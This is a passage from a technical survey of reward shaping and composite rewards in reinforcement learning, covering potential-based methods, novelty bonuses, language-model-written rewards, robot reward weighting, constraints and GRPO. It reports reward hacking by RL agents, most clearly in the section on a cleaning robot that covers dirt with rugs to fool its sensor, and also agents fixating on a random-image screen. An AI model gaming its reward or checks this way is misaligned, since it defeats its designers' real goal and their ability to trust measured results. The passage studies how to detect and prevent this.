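| Task and standard | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Simpler potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
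| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 36 | 38 | 54 | 376 |
| Ball maze, goal within 1,000 steps | 64 | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

The simpler potential also preserves the best policy, but it penalizes the agent for leaving the subgoal by taking away the reward it got there. In the four-rooms environment, this made learning about seven times slower than learning without shaping.

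The evidence for human subgoals is weaker than the averages suggest, because their advantage over no shaping was statistically significant only in the ball maze, where random subgoals helped almost as much. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of random subgoals lay on a best route in the four-rooms task, compared with 20% in the maze and none in the arm task. Human subgoals therefore had more room to improve on random ones in the arm task, where they did significantly better.

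Subgoals are easy to collect, but η needs tuning. In both navigation tasks, the best value was a hundredth of the goal reward. In the four-rooms task, setting η equal to the goal reward made learning worse.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration gives the agent a whole route, and the designer can use the returns along that route as potentials. If someone drives the robot correctly through the corridor with three junctions, the returns from the junctions are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In larger tasks, a neural network learns to estimate the return from each demonstrated state.

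*Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) applies this method when the new task differs from the demonstrated one. The network has no data about states the demonstrator never visited, so its estimates and the shaping rewards there may be random. The remedy is to train the network to output 0 for those states, which discourages the agent from straying far from the demonstrations. This helps if the two tasks are similar, but it can delay the agent in finding a better route elsewhere.

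*D-Shape* (2022) takes goals from a demonstration. It adds a goal to the agent's state and gives the agent a potential-based reward for approaching that goal. Because the goal is part of the state, the ordinary invariance theorem applies.

Potentials can also depend on actions as well as states. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) trains a generative model, a network that learns what the demonstrated behaviour looks like, and uses it as this kind of potential. As with look-ahead advice, the agent then has to add the potential back to its Q-values.

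All these methods require someone who can perform the task. That may be impractical for a robot with many joints, or for a helicopter that only an expert can fly.

### Live feedback from a trainer

People can often judge how well a task is done even if they can't do it themselves. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The paper's system, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores steps without feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention.

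If the agent acts several times per second, the human trainer can't respond to each action separately, so TAMER divides each feedback signal among the most recent steps, using a probability distribution over the trainer's reaction time. The remaining credit-assignment problem is much smaller than the one created by a reward at the end of a long episode.

TAMER uses no base reward, so it isn't reward shaping in the sense used for potential-based methods, and policy invariance doesn't apply. The best policy is the one the trainer approves of most. Other researchers, including Thomaz and Breazeal in their 2006 work with a virtual kitchen, had added human signals to the base reward. Knox, Fasel and Stone argue for keeping the two separate in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009).

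A human trainer's signal may already account for an action's long-term consequences. For example, a good checkers teacher may criticise a move that loses no pieces now but will lose the game later. Such criticism is closer to a Q-value than to a reward for one step. An ordinary learning algorithm would also add up all the later feedback, which is unnecessary if each signal already judges the action as a whole. Adding up the feedback could also teach the agent to repeat a praised movement, just as the soccer robot kept touching the ball.

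In Tetris, human feedback helped TAMER agents learn quickly but limited how well they eventually played. They cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Of the four methods compared with TAMER, one cleared 5 lines at that point and the other three were still playing at random. But three of the four later did far better than TAMER, and the best reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

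Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the agent improves, as Skinner did with his pigeons, but they had not tested this in an experiment. If trainers do this, the feedback that TAMER learns to predict would change during training.

### Bonuses for novelty

Novelty bonuses require no knowledge of the task. A count-based bonus rewards the agent for visiting states it has seldom seen, commonly using the formula

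F = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The program only has to keep a table of counts, but this stops working when the agent sees camera images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Some methods therefore estimate how often the agent has seen similar states.

*Random network distillation* (RND) avoids counting. It uses a neural network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network g to reproduce the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the squared error:

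F = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The second network has been trained many times on familiar states, so its error there is small. On unfamiliar states the error is usually larger, so the agent gets a bigger bonus. The extra computation comes from running two networks and training one of them.

Another type of bonus rewards the agent when it fails to predict what will happen next. This works badly if part of the environment stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus didn't fade, and the agent stayed to watch. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon also ran into a version of this problem, because of the game's animated bushes.

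Random network distillation (RND) is less susceptible to randomness in the environment because it trains a network to reproduce a fixed function of the current observation rather than to predict the next one. It can still distort behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND take needless risks near dangerous enemies, a behaviour researchers call "dancing with skulls".

Designers can reduce the weight of the bonus until the odd behaviour stops, but this also makes the bonus less useful for exploration and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

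### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues proposed *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM) to make novelty bonuses safe. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all. In an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the shaping reward on the last step is

−( F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ )

PBIM subtracts the agent's bonuses on the last step of an episode, scaled up by powers of γ to offset discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. PBIM subtracts about 3.72 on the last step, which is also worth 2.71 when discounted to the start, so the discounted total is zero.

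The same holds partway through an episode. Whatever the agent does next, it will eventually lose any further bonuses it collects, so only the bonuses it already has affect the shaping total from then on. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. Count-based and RND bonuses meet this requirement, but most "empowerment" bonuses don't, because they reward an agent for how much influence its future actions could have.

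PBIM gives the agent quick feedback about novelty, but there is a long reward horizon for learning that novelty is worthless. The agent can therefore use the bonus to explore before learning to disregard it.

The delay also means that the last step brings a large penalty, because novelty bonuses are normally positive. The agent may therefore at first learn to avoid the states near the end of an episode, which are often the ones it should visit in tasks that need exploration. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus on every step and cancels the adjusted amounts at the end. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) left the version without this adjustment out of its tests in a harder environment because it had done so poorly in a simple one.

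*Generalized reward matching* (GRM) allows earlier repayment. It may subtract a bonus at any later time, or in instalments, as long as it subtracts the whole bonus exactly once, with interest. In the simplest version, repayment comes after a fixed delay of D steps, or when the episode ends if that is sooner:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γᴰ

A delay of zero cancels each bonus immediately, which is the same as no shaping. A delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. A delay of D = 1 gives the look-back advice formula, with the bonus in place of the potential.

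Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM and GRM in a small grid world with a locked door and in a cliff-walking task. Both methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

### Correcting only the misleading bonuses

Long episodes are harder for PBIM, because the deduction for an early bonus grows exponentially with episode length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Forbes and colleagues found in 2025 that this prevented agents trained with PBIM from learning Montezuma's Revenge at all.

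Their alternative, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), is the method mentioned earlier that adjusts a bonus only when it would reverse the base reward's verdict on an action. To check this, it keeps separate value estimates for the base reward and the bonuses. An action's combined value is

Q_base + F + γV_bonus(s′)

ADOPS compares an action's combined value with V_base + V_bonus, the combined value of following the current policy. If the action is worse than the policy under the base reward, ADOPS lowers the shaping reward F just enough to keep the action's combined value below the policy's. If the action is at least as good as the policy under the base reward, ADOPS raises F where necessary to make the action's combined value at least as high as the policy's.

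Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in base reward and 2 in bonuses, for a total of 12. Going to watch a flickering screen is worth 8 in base reward, plus a bonus of 3 now and 4 later, for a total of 15. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus by slightly more than 3, which brings the total just below 12. A different detour, worth 8 in base reward and 3 in bonuses, totals 11, so ADOPS does not change its bonus.

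The proof that the correction preserves the best policy assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on a policy it could improve by changing a single action. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with the unmodified bonus and gradually introduces the correction.

The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge used RND for the bonus. It also included PIES, which Forbes and colleagues set to fade the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training.

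| Method | Runs | Score compared with unmodified RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 for each version | Never scored |
| GRM with D = 1 | 10 for each version | Lower (p = 0.009 with normalisation, 0.031 without) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, but not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PIES did well at first but got worse as the bonus approached zero, and it never recovered. In this game, agents seem to need the bonus throughout training, which would explain why taking it back or fading it out hurt performance. The early success of PIES may also mean that the standard bonus was too large. A version of ADOPES that started with half the bonus learned faster than the other methods.

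The advantage of ADOPES over plain RND comes from one game, and a p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence with this many comparisons. The evidence against PBIM is stronger than single runs alone would provide, because the same failure can be predicted from the arithmetic for any long episode unless γ is very close to 1.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write a shaping reward as a short program. For a robot that has to open a drawer, the program might add up terms for moving the gripper to the handle, closing it, and pulling the drawer out. Eureka and Text2Reward, both published in 2024, are early systems that produce rewards this way. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach as generating several candidate programs, evaluating or refining them, and training on the one that looks best.

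To write a reward function as code, a language model needs a description of the task and of the quantities the code can read, such as joint angles. Writing a candidate function takes little compute compared with training an agent to test it. The generated rewards generally aren't potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

Wu and colleagues add that a reward may be useful at one stage of training and not at another. An untrained arm may learn nothing from a strict reward that would suit a competent one, while a reward for approaching the handle may distract an arm that can already reach it. Their method, RHyVE, therefore tests candidate rewards on the agent as it currently is:

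1. Save a checkpoint, which includes the policy, the value estimates and the state of the training algorithm.
2. Make one copy for each candidate reward and train it on that reward for a short time.
3. Score all the copies by the same measure of success at the task.
4. Repeat the test to see whether the same candidate keeps winning, and by how much.
5. Do the same at later checkpoints.

If one candidate reward wins consistently, RHyVE uses it throughout. If an early winner is later overtaken for good, RHyVE trains on the early winner first and then switches to the reward that overtook it. If the results are unclear, it avoids switching. The extra training is proportional to the product of the number of checkpoints, the number of candidates and the length of each test, so Wu and colleagues, who used three candidates, recommend the method only when there are few.

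The main task was FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated arm opens a cabinet drawer. At early checkpoints, the ranking of the rewards was unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent feedback. Later, a reward closer to the real task ranked first. The table shows average success scores over eight runs with hand-designed rewards.

| Training | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
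| Task reward throughout, plus as much extra training as the tests use | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Frequent feedback for a short warm-up, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same with a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then the task reward with the old value estimates as a potential | 0.314 | 0.036 |

Extra training explains much of the gain in the peak score, but not the gain in the final score. The potential in the last row was meant to smooth the switch. It should leave the best policy for the task reward unchanged, but it came from values learned under a different reward, and the agent kept little of its gain.

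When language models wrote the rewards, the results depended on the set of candidates. A short warm-up raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in a barely filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a more carefully chosen one. For the second set, the paper gives two different scores, 0.298 and 0.125, for a schedule chosen on separate runs, so it is unclear how well the selection worked there.

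The results also varied widely between runs. All the methods reached the maximum peak score in a second task, balancing a ball, and none had any real success in a third, stacking cubes. Wu and colleagues don't claim that switching is safe. After the last switch, the agent trains on the final reward, so the best policy under that reward is the intended one only if the reward matches the base reward closely enough.

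### Potentials from images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can judge progress without access to joint angles or other internal data. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give such a model pairs of images from the agent's experience, along with a sentence describing the goal. The model labels one image as closer to the goal or indicates no preference.

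A smaller network then learns a score r for each image, so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(r(i)) / [ exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)) ]

Developers use the same formula to learn rewards for language models from human preferences. Here, the score becomes a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if the episode has ended

The potential is 0.9 times the sigmoid of the score, and the sigmoid maps any score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 gives a potential of 0.45, and a score of 2 gives about 0.79. The base reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the reward for the last step from a state with potential 0.79 is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. The factor of 0.9 keeps this reward at or above 0.1, which gives the agent an incentive to finish.

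An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used the learned score as the whole reward. If the vision-language model wrongly preferred images of the gripper hovering beside a drawer, the agent could learn to hover. Müller and Kudenko use the score as a potential instead, so the same mistake would at worst slow learning. This lets them use a small, cheap model that makes more mistakes. They report faster learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, and link the size of the gain to the accuracy of the model's answers.

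In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways to get rewards from language models. Rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal matched the real task poorly. Reward code written by the model matched it better, but needed a suitable symbolic description of the environment. Learning from the model's preferences worked best, although the resulting rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

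Müller and Kudenko's potential changes as the network learns from new comparisons, and they recalculate the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each update. The agent's behaviour determines which images the model compares, so Bahrpeyma's caveat about potentials that depend on the learner applies until the potential stops changing.

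## Adding several rewards together: weights, scales and trade-offs

Walking robots usually train on a composite reward with many terms, such as matching a commanded speed, staying upright and saving energy. Designers most often combine the terms as a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights set an exchange rate between rewards. Suppose a delivery robot earns 2 for each parcel and loses 0.5 for each percent of battery it uses. Another parcel is then worth delivering if it takes less than 4% of the battery, because 2 / 0.5 = 4. Doubling both weights doesn't change this rate, so the best policy stays the same, although some learning algorithms are sensitive to the overall size of the reward.

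A reward term's influence on the choice between policies depends on both its weight and how much the policies' scores on it differ. If every reasonable policy scores between 0.90 and 0.95 for smooth driving, that term can make their totals differ by at most 0.5, even with a weight of 10.

Weights also depend on the units of the terms they multiply. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives three four-legged robots a weight of 1.5 for matching the commanded velocity and −0.0002 for the squared torque in their joints. Squared torques can be large numbers, and a total of 7,500 would cancel a perfect velocity score. For a humanoid called the G1, the weight on knee torque is −0.00000015, more than a thousand times smaller. The two kinds of robot may use very different torques, so the smaller weight doesn't mean that the designers cared a thousand times less about torque.

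A term's effective weight also depends on how often the agent receives it. If a robot acts 100 times a second and receives a reward of 1 at each step, a single reward of 100 for arriving equals one second of per-step reward. If the designer doubles the control frequency, the arrival reward equals only half a second of per-step reward.

*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) compares simulated legged robots at different control frequencies. It averages the torque penalty over the simulation steps within each control step, which keeps the balance between the reward terms the same across frequencies. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) multiply the whole reward by the length of a step, so that each weight is a rate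 per second. Their robot has twelve leg joints and six arm joints, and they average the smoothness reward over each group so that the legs don't count for more just because they have more joints.

### Eleven points for posture

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run and turn on command. They added rewards for good posture, either directly at every step or as potentials. The table shows the positive reward terms for the direct version.

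| Term | Weight | Most it can pay per step |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | 10 | 10 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 5 | 5 |
| Keeping the body upright | 5 | 5 |
| Keeping the body 0.60 m above the ground | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping the legs straight and symmetrical | 1 | 4 |

The leg term has the smallest weight, but it can add twice as much reward as the height term because it sums four scores that each go up to 1. The posture terms therefore account for 11 of the 26 points available per step (42%), and a robot with perfect posture receives all 11 even if it stands still when told to run.

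The velocity term is 10 × exp(−error² / 0.5), with the error in metres per second. A robot running 0.33 m/s too fast or too slow loses 2 points, the same as for missing the height target completely. It would lose more by earning no posture points than by ignoring the commanded velocity.

Jeon and colleagues first tuned the base reward, which consisted of the velocity and turning terms plus penalties for jerky actions, high torques and falls. They then kept its weights fixed and trained policies with three rewards: the base reward alone, the base reward with direct posture terms, and the base reward with the same posture functions as potentials. They ran each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots per run, and compared the policies by the base reward they earned.

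All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The version with potentials reached a slightly higher base return slightly sooner, and its variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the base reward alone. Without posture terms, the robots ran with their legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns, which both kinds of shaping corrected. Since the robots with potentials also earned more base reward, the inward-turned gait was probably only a local optimum under the base reward.

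The direct terms influenced the finished policy more than the potentials did. Robots trained with direct terms ran at an average height of 0.596 m, close to the 0.60 m target, while those trained with potentials settled at 0.639 m. The direct terms also slightly lowered the base return compared with no shaping.

Potential-based and direct posture rewards differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potentials worked about equally well across most of this range. Large weights on the direct rewards made the robot pursue posture at the expense of running. A large weight on the upright term did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

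Much of this tolerance comes from how the rewards add up. At ten times its normal weight, the direct upright term can add 50 on every step, more than three times the 15 available for obeying commands. The corresponding potential has a normal weight of 1. At ten times that weight, its rewards total at most 10 over a whole episode, because they cancel except for the difference between the potential's values at the end and the start.

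That sum leaves out discounting. Jeon and colleagues also set γ to 1 in the shaping term, because training with a discounted shaping term was unstable, but they kept it at 0.99 in the learning algorithm. The instability is in line with a 2009 analysis by Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko. Using different values of γ gives up strict policy invariance, but the leftover reward is only 1% of the potential, or at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 11 from the direct terms.

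### Weights in more recent robots

Potentials made a bigger difference in *MAPL* (2026), which learns rewards for walking robots from preferences about several criteria. Removing the potentials slowed learning and substantially lowered final performance on all four tasks. But adding potentials to two competing methods often made training unstable or stalled it early. The paper suggests that those methods' rewards were poorly structured, which is plausible, but the comparison didn't test this. Together with the humanoid results, this suggests that potentials make weights easier to tune when the underlying scores are sensible, but can't be relied on to fix bad ones.

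Introducing penalties gradually also makes the exact weights less important. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all its penalty weights linearly from zero during training, so a robot can learn to move before it has to move efficiently. One set of weights worked for all of the roughly one thousand robot designs, though the researchers still adjusted four weights to improve the humanoids' gait. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) lets a program adapt the weights while a simulated four-legged robot learns.

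A weighted sum also hides why the agent gained or lost reward. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a negative total doesn't show whether a two-legged robot adopted an unnatural pose or overloaded its motors. *SSR* (2026), a system for humanoids on rough ground, therefore trains a separate value network for each of several groups of rewards. It then sums the groups' advantages with weights of 1.0 for locomotion, 0.25 for footholds and 0.2 for style. If the value estimates were perfect, this would be the same as weighting the rewards, because advantages add up in the same way. In practice, it helps because each network has a simpler quantity to learn. Some methods for language models also rescale each term within a group of answers, which does change the effective weights.

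### A balanced policy that no weights select

Suppose a robot has three possible policies, which a designer scores for speed and economy:

- Fast: (10, 0)
- Frugal: (0, 10)
- Balanced: (4, 4)

The balanced policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other available policy is at least as good on both scores and better on one. But no choice of weights gives it the highest total. If speed has weight w and economy has weight 1 − w, the fast, frugal and balanced policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One weight is always at least 0.5, so either the fast or the frugal policy scores at least 5, which is more than the balanced policy's 4. If the balanced policy scored (6, 6), it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

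Randomising can remove the problem. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose between the fast and the frugal policy averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both scores. If only the averages matter, the balanced policy isn't worth having. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the average returns an agent can achieve in a discounted task form a convex shape, so its edge has no dents where weighted sums could miss a good policy.

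Even then, the weights may not lead to the mixture the designer wants. With equal weights, the fast policy, the frugal policy and every mixture of the two score 5, so the learner may settle on the fast policy instead of the even mixture.

Randomising doesn't help if every run has to be acceptable, because each run still scores zero on either speed or economy. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation, and then a weighted sum can miss the compromise they want.

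*Chebyshev scalarisation* can find the balanced policy because it picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 for the fast and frugal policies but only 6 for the balanced one. However, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that Chebyshev scalarisation did better than weighted sums in one experiment and worse in another. With both methods, many different weights led to policies that the researchers had already found.

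Rules like this are also harder to learn, because the Bellman equation assumes that rewards add up over time. Suppose an agent earns (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, and the designer cares about the lower of the two totals. Both totals are 1, so the lower total is 1, but taking the lower reward on each step and adding the results gives 0. The agent has to remember what it has already collected to choose well.

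### Multiplying terms and switching them off

Multiplying the terms within each step avoids this difficulty, because the result is still an ordinary reward that adds up over time. If the three policies' scores came from a single step, the products would be 0, 0 and 16, so the balanced policy would score highest.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a product to reward a simulated four-legged robot for placing its arm in a given position and orientation under lunar gravity. They multiply a position score by an orientation score, each between 0 and 1. The reward can rise when one score improves at the expense of the other, although they write that it cannot. For example, if the position score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the orientation score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Trade-offs depend on the percentage change in each score, so a high score on one can't make up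 for a score near zero on the other.

If one score in a product is near zero, improving the others barely raises the reward. When the target is two metres away, for example, a strict position score is practically zero, so turning the arm correctly earns almost nothing. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make the scores more lenient when errors are large. They also multiply by a score for how close the robot's body is to the target, which stops rising once the target is within comfortable reach. The robot therefore gains reward mainly by walking closer at first, and then only by improving the arm's pose. The trained robot had average errors of 3.22 cm and 6.83°.

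Designers can use both sums and products in one reward. *Walk Like Dogs* (2025) takes a weighted sum of three scores, with a weight of 1 for imitating a recorded motion, 0.5 for position and heading, and 0.1 for smooth movement. Each score is a product of factors. The imitation score has five, so a robot that gets 0.9 on each has an imitation score of only 0.59.

A *gate* switches reward terms on or off. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses gates to reward a humanoid for the timing of its steps when it should walk, and to apply other terms when it should run or stand. This lets the designer reward each gait without penalising the others.

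Gates can also enforce safety limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use Constraints as Terminations, which multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ rises with the most serious violation at that moment. It also treats δ as the probability that the episode has ended, so a violation reduces all later rewards. For their robot, δ can reach 0.25 for a soft limit, such as walking too fast, and is 1 for a hard limit, such as hitting the ground with the body.

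This gate weakens penalties during a violation, so a violation can raise the reward. Suppose the robot earns 2 for its task but loses 3 for using a lot of power, for a total of −1. If it also breaks a soft limit and δ is 0.25, the total rises to −0.75, and if it breaks a hard limit, the total rises to 0. If the total were positive, a violation would still lower it, but the power penalty would be weaker just when the robot was straining its motors.

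Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by making every term positive. They replace the penalty for power P with a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), which is highest when the robot uses no power. A violation can then only reduce the return. But this reward flattens out as P grows, so a robot that already uses far more power than μ loses little by using even more. They set μ to half the motors' nominal peak power, so a robot running at that peak still earns 14% of the maximum power reward.

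In simulation, their robot broke no hard limits and spent up to ten times less time breaking soft limits than a robot trained without constraints. They stress that the soft limits are strong preferences rather than guarantees, because the robot will break one if doing so earns enough reward.

### Meeting one requirement before pursuing another

A designer can also rank the goals. With *thresholded priority*, the agent must first reach a set level on one goal and then do as well as possible on the other. If speed must be at least 4, the frugal policy is too slow, and the balanced policy beats the fast one on economy. The designer doesn't need an exchange rate but does have to choose the threshold.

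*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines how such rules can go wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a courier has to deliver at least 90% of its parcels on average, and otherwise should be as fast as possible. The main road is open half the time. Whether it is open or closed, the courier can take a slow route that always succeeds or a fast one that succeeds 80% of the time. It could take the fast route when the road is open and the slow one otherwise, and still deliver 90% overall. But if it applies the threshold separately in each situation, it always rejects the fast route, because 80% is below 90%, so it meets the requirement but is slower than necessary.

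### Letting a limit set the weight

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, a designer can state a limit and let the program find the weight. The task is then to maximise the expected return J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as energy use, at or below a limit b. The agent trains on

J_R − λ(J_C − b)

and the program adjusts the penalty weight λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b))

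Here η is a small step size. If η is 0.001 and the robot uses 100 joules against a limit of 60, λ rises by 0.04. If the robot later uses 50 joules, λ falls by 0.01. The penalty therefore grows while the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks when it uses less than the limit.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used this method to train BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall, to walk efficiently. They also tried nine fixed energy penalties, with weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Small weights didn't save enough energy, and large ones made the robot unstable, so it often fell. With a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, the learned weight brought energy use down to the limit while the robot kept walking. (Their paper prints the update with a minus sign before η, which would weaken the penalty when the robot exceeds the limit. This is probably a misprint, since they describe λ as rising in that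 case.)

On the real robot, over ten runs of ten seconds at about 0.12 m/s, the motors averaged 1.7 watts with the constraint and 3.9 watts with a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues picked runs with similar speeds for this comparison. In simulation at a similar speed, the difference was smaller, with 2.2 watts for the constraint and 3.1 watts for the penalty.

A limit in joules is easier to reason about than a weight, but the method still needed tuning. Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules before choosing 60. Their best version had only two constraints, energy and left-right symmetry. When they added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact, episodes became much shorter, and none of the methods they tested met the self-collision limit.

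Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that designers should use constraints for requirements that aren't negotiable. Raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. In a small classification task, they required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried produced an average of 70%, but when the weight was learned, 15 of 20 step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, and that penalties are the better choice for preferences.

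A learned weight can still miss the balanced policy. Suppose the designer requires an economy score of at least 4. The agent still maximises a weighted sum at each value of λ, so it prefers the fast policy when λ is below 1 and the frugal policy when λ is above 1. As λ moves around 1, the agent switches between these two and never settles on the balanced policy. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same failure in a problem with a continuous range of solutions, where the basic update doesn't converge. Damping the changes in λ solved it. They treat damping as equivalent to adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which can also select the balanced policy. For instance, subtracting the squared shortfall in economy gives the fast policy 10 − 16 = −6, while the balanced policy still scores 4.

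### A robot that hides dirt under rugs

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty meant to reduce a simple form of reward hacking. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The true goal is to put the dirt in the bin, but the robot can also cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it can't distinguish a clean cell from a covered one.

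One agent's reward was based on changes in the sensor's count. A second agent had the same reward but lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Both also received potential-based shaping rewards for approaching the dirt or the bin.

| | Sensor reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
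| Dirt put in the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Penalised events | 2 | 1 |

The penalty agent stopped covering dirt and delivered half of it, even though its final sensor count was no higher. But the experiment doesn't show how much of this the penalty caused, because Osei also trained that agent for longer and describes giving it demonstrations of cleaning without covering dirt, which made up half of each training batch. The demonstrations were probably essential, since in an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote them, the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without a penalty.

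Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, but the penalty weight stays at 2 throughout, so the training reward is an ordinary weighted sum. It works as a correction because every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's hands:

increase in sensor count = deliveries + penalised events

With a penalty of 1 per event, the total reward before shaping would therefore equal the number of deliveries, which is the true goal. With a penalty of 2, it equals deliveries minus penalised events. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but the designer has supplied equivalent information by identifying every way to cheat. In a more complicated environment, the designer might miss an exploit, which would then go unpenalised.

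The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, so a final count of 23 is an increase of 3. That matches the penalty agent's two deliveries and one penalised event. The penalised event must have been a piece of dirt the agent was still carrying, although the paper describes its policy as one that doesn't abandon dirt in this way. For the other agent, the paper reports the same final count of 23 but an increase of only 2. Both agents trained on a single fixed layout, and the main comparison uses one final run of each.

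## Composite rewards in language-model training

Developers also train language models on composite rewards. Most of the terms describe qualities developers want in the finished model, such as correct answers, readable layout or reasonable length. These terms still conflict, and one of the most widely used training algorithms changes their effective weights in ways that are easy to miss.

### From a group of answers to a training signal

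A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a finite length.

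Yang and colleagues name two algorithms that dominate current practice. The older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate values. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) avoids the second network by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, a program scores each one, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

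Training then makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

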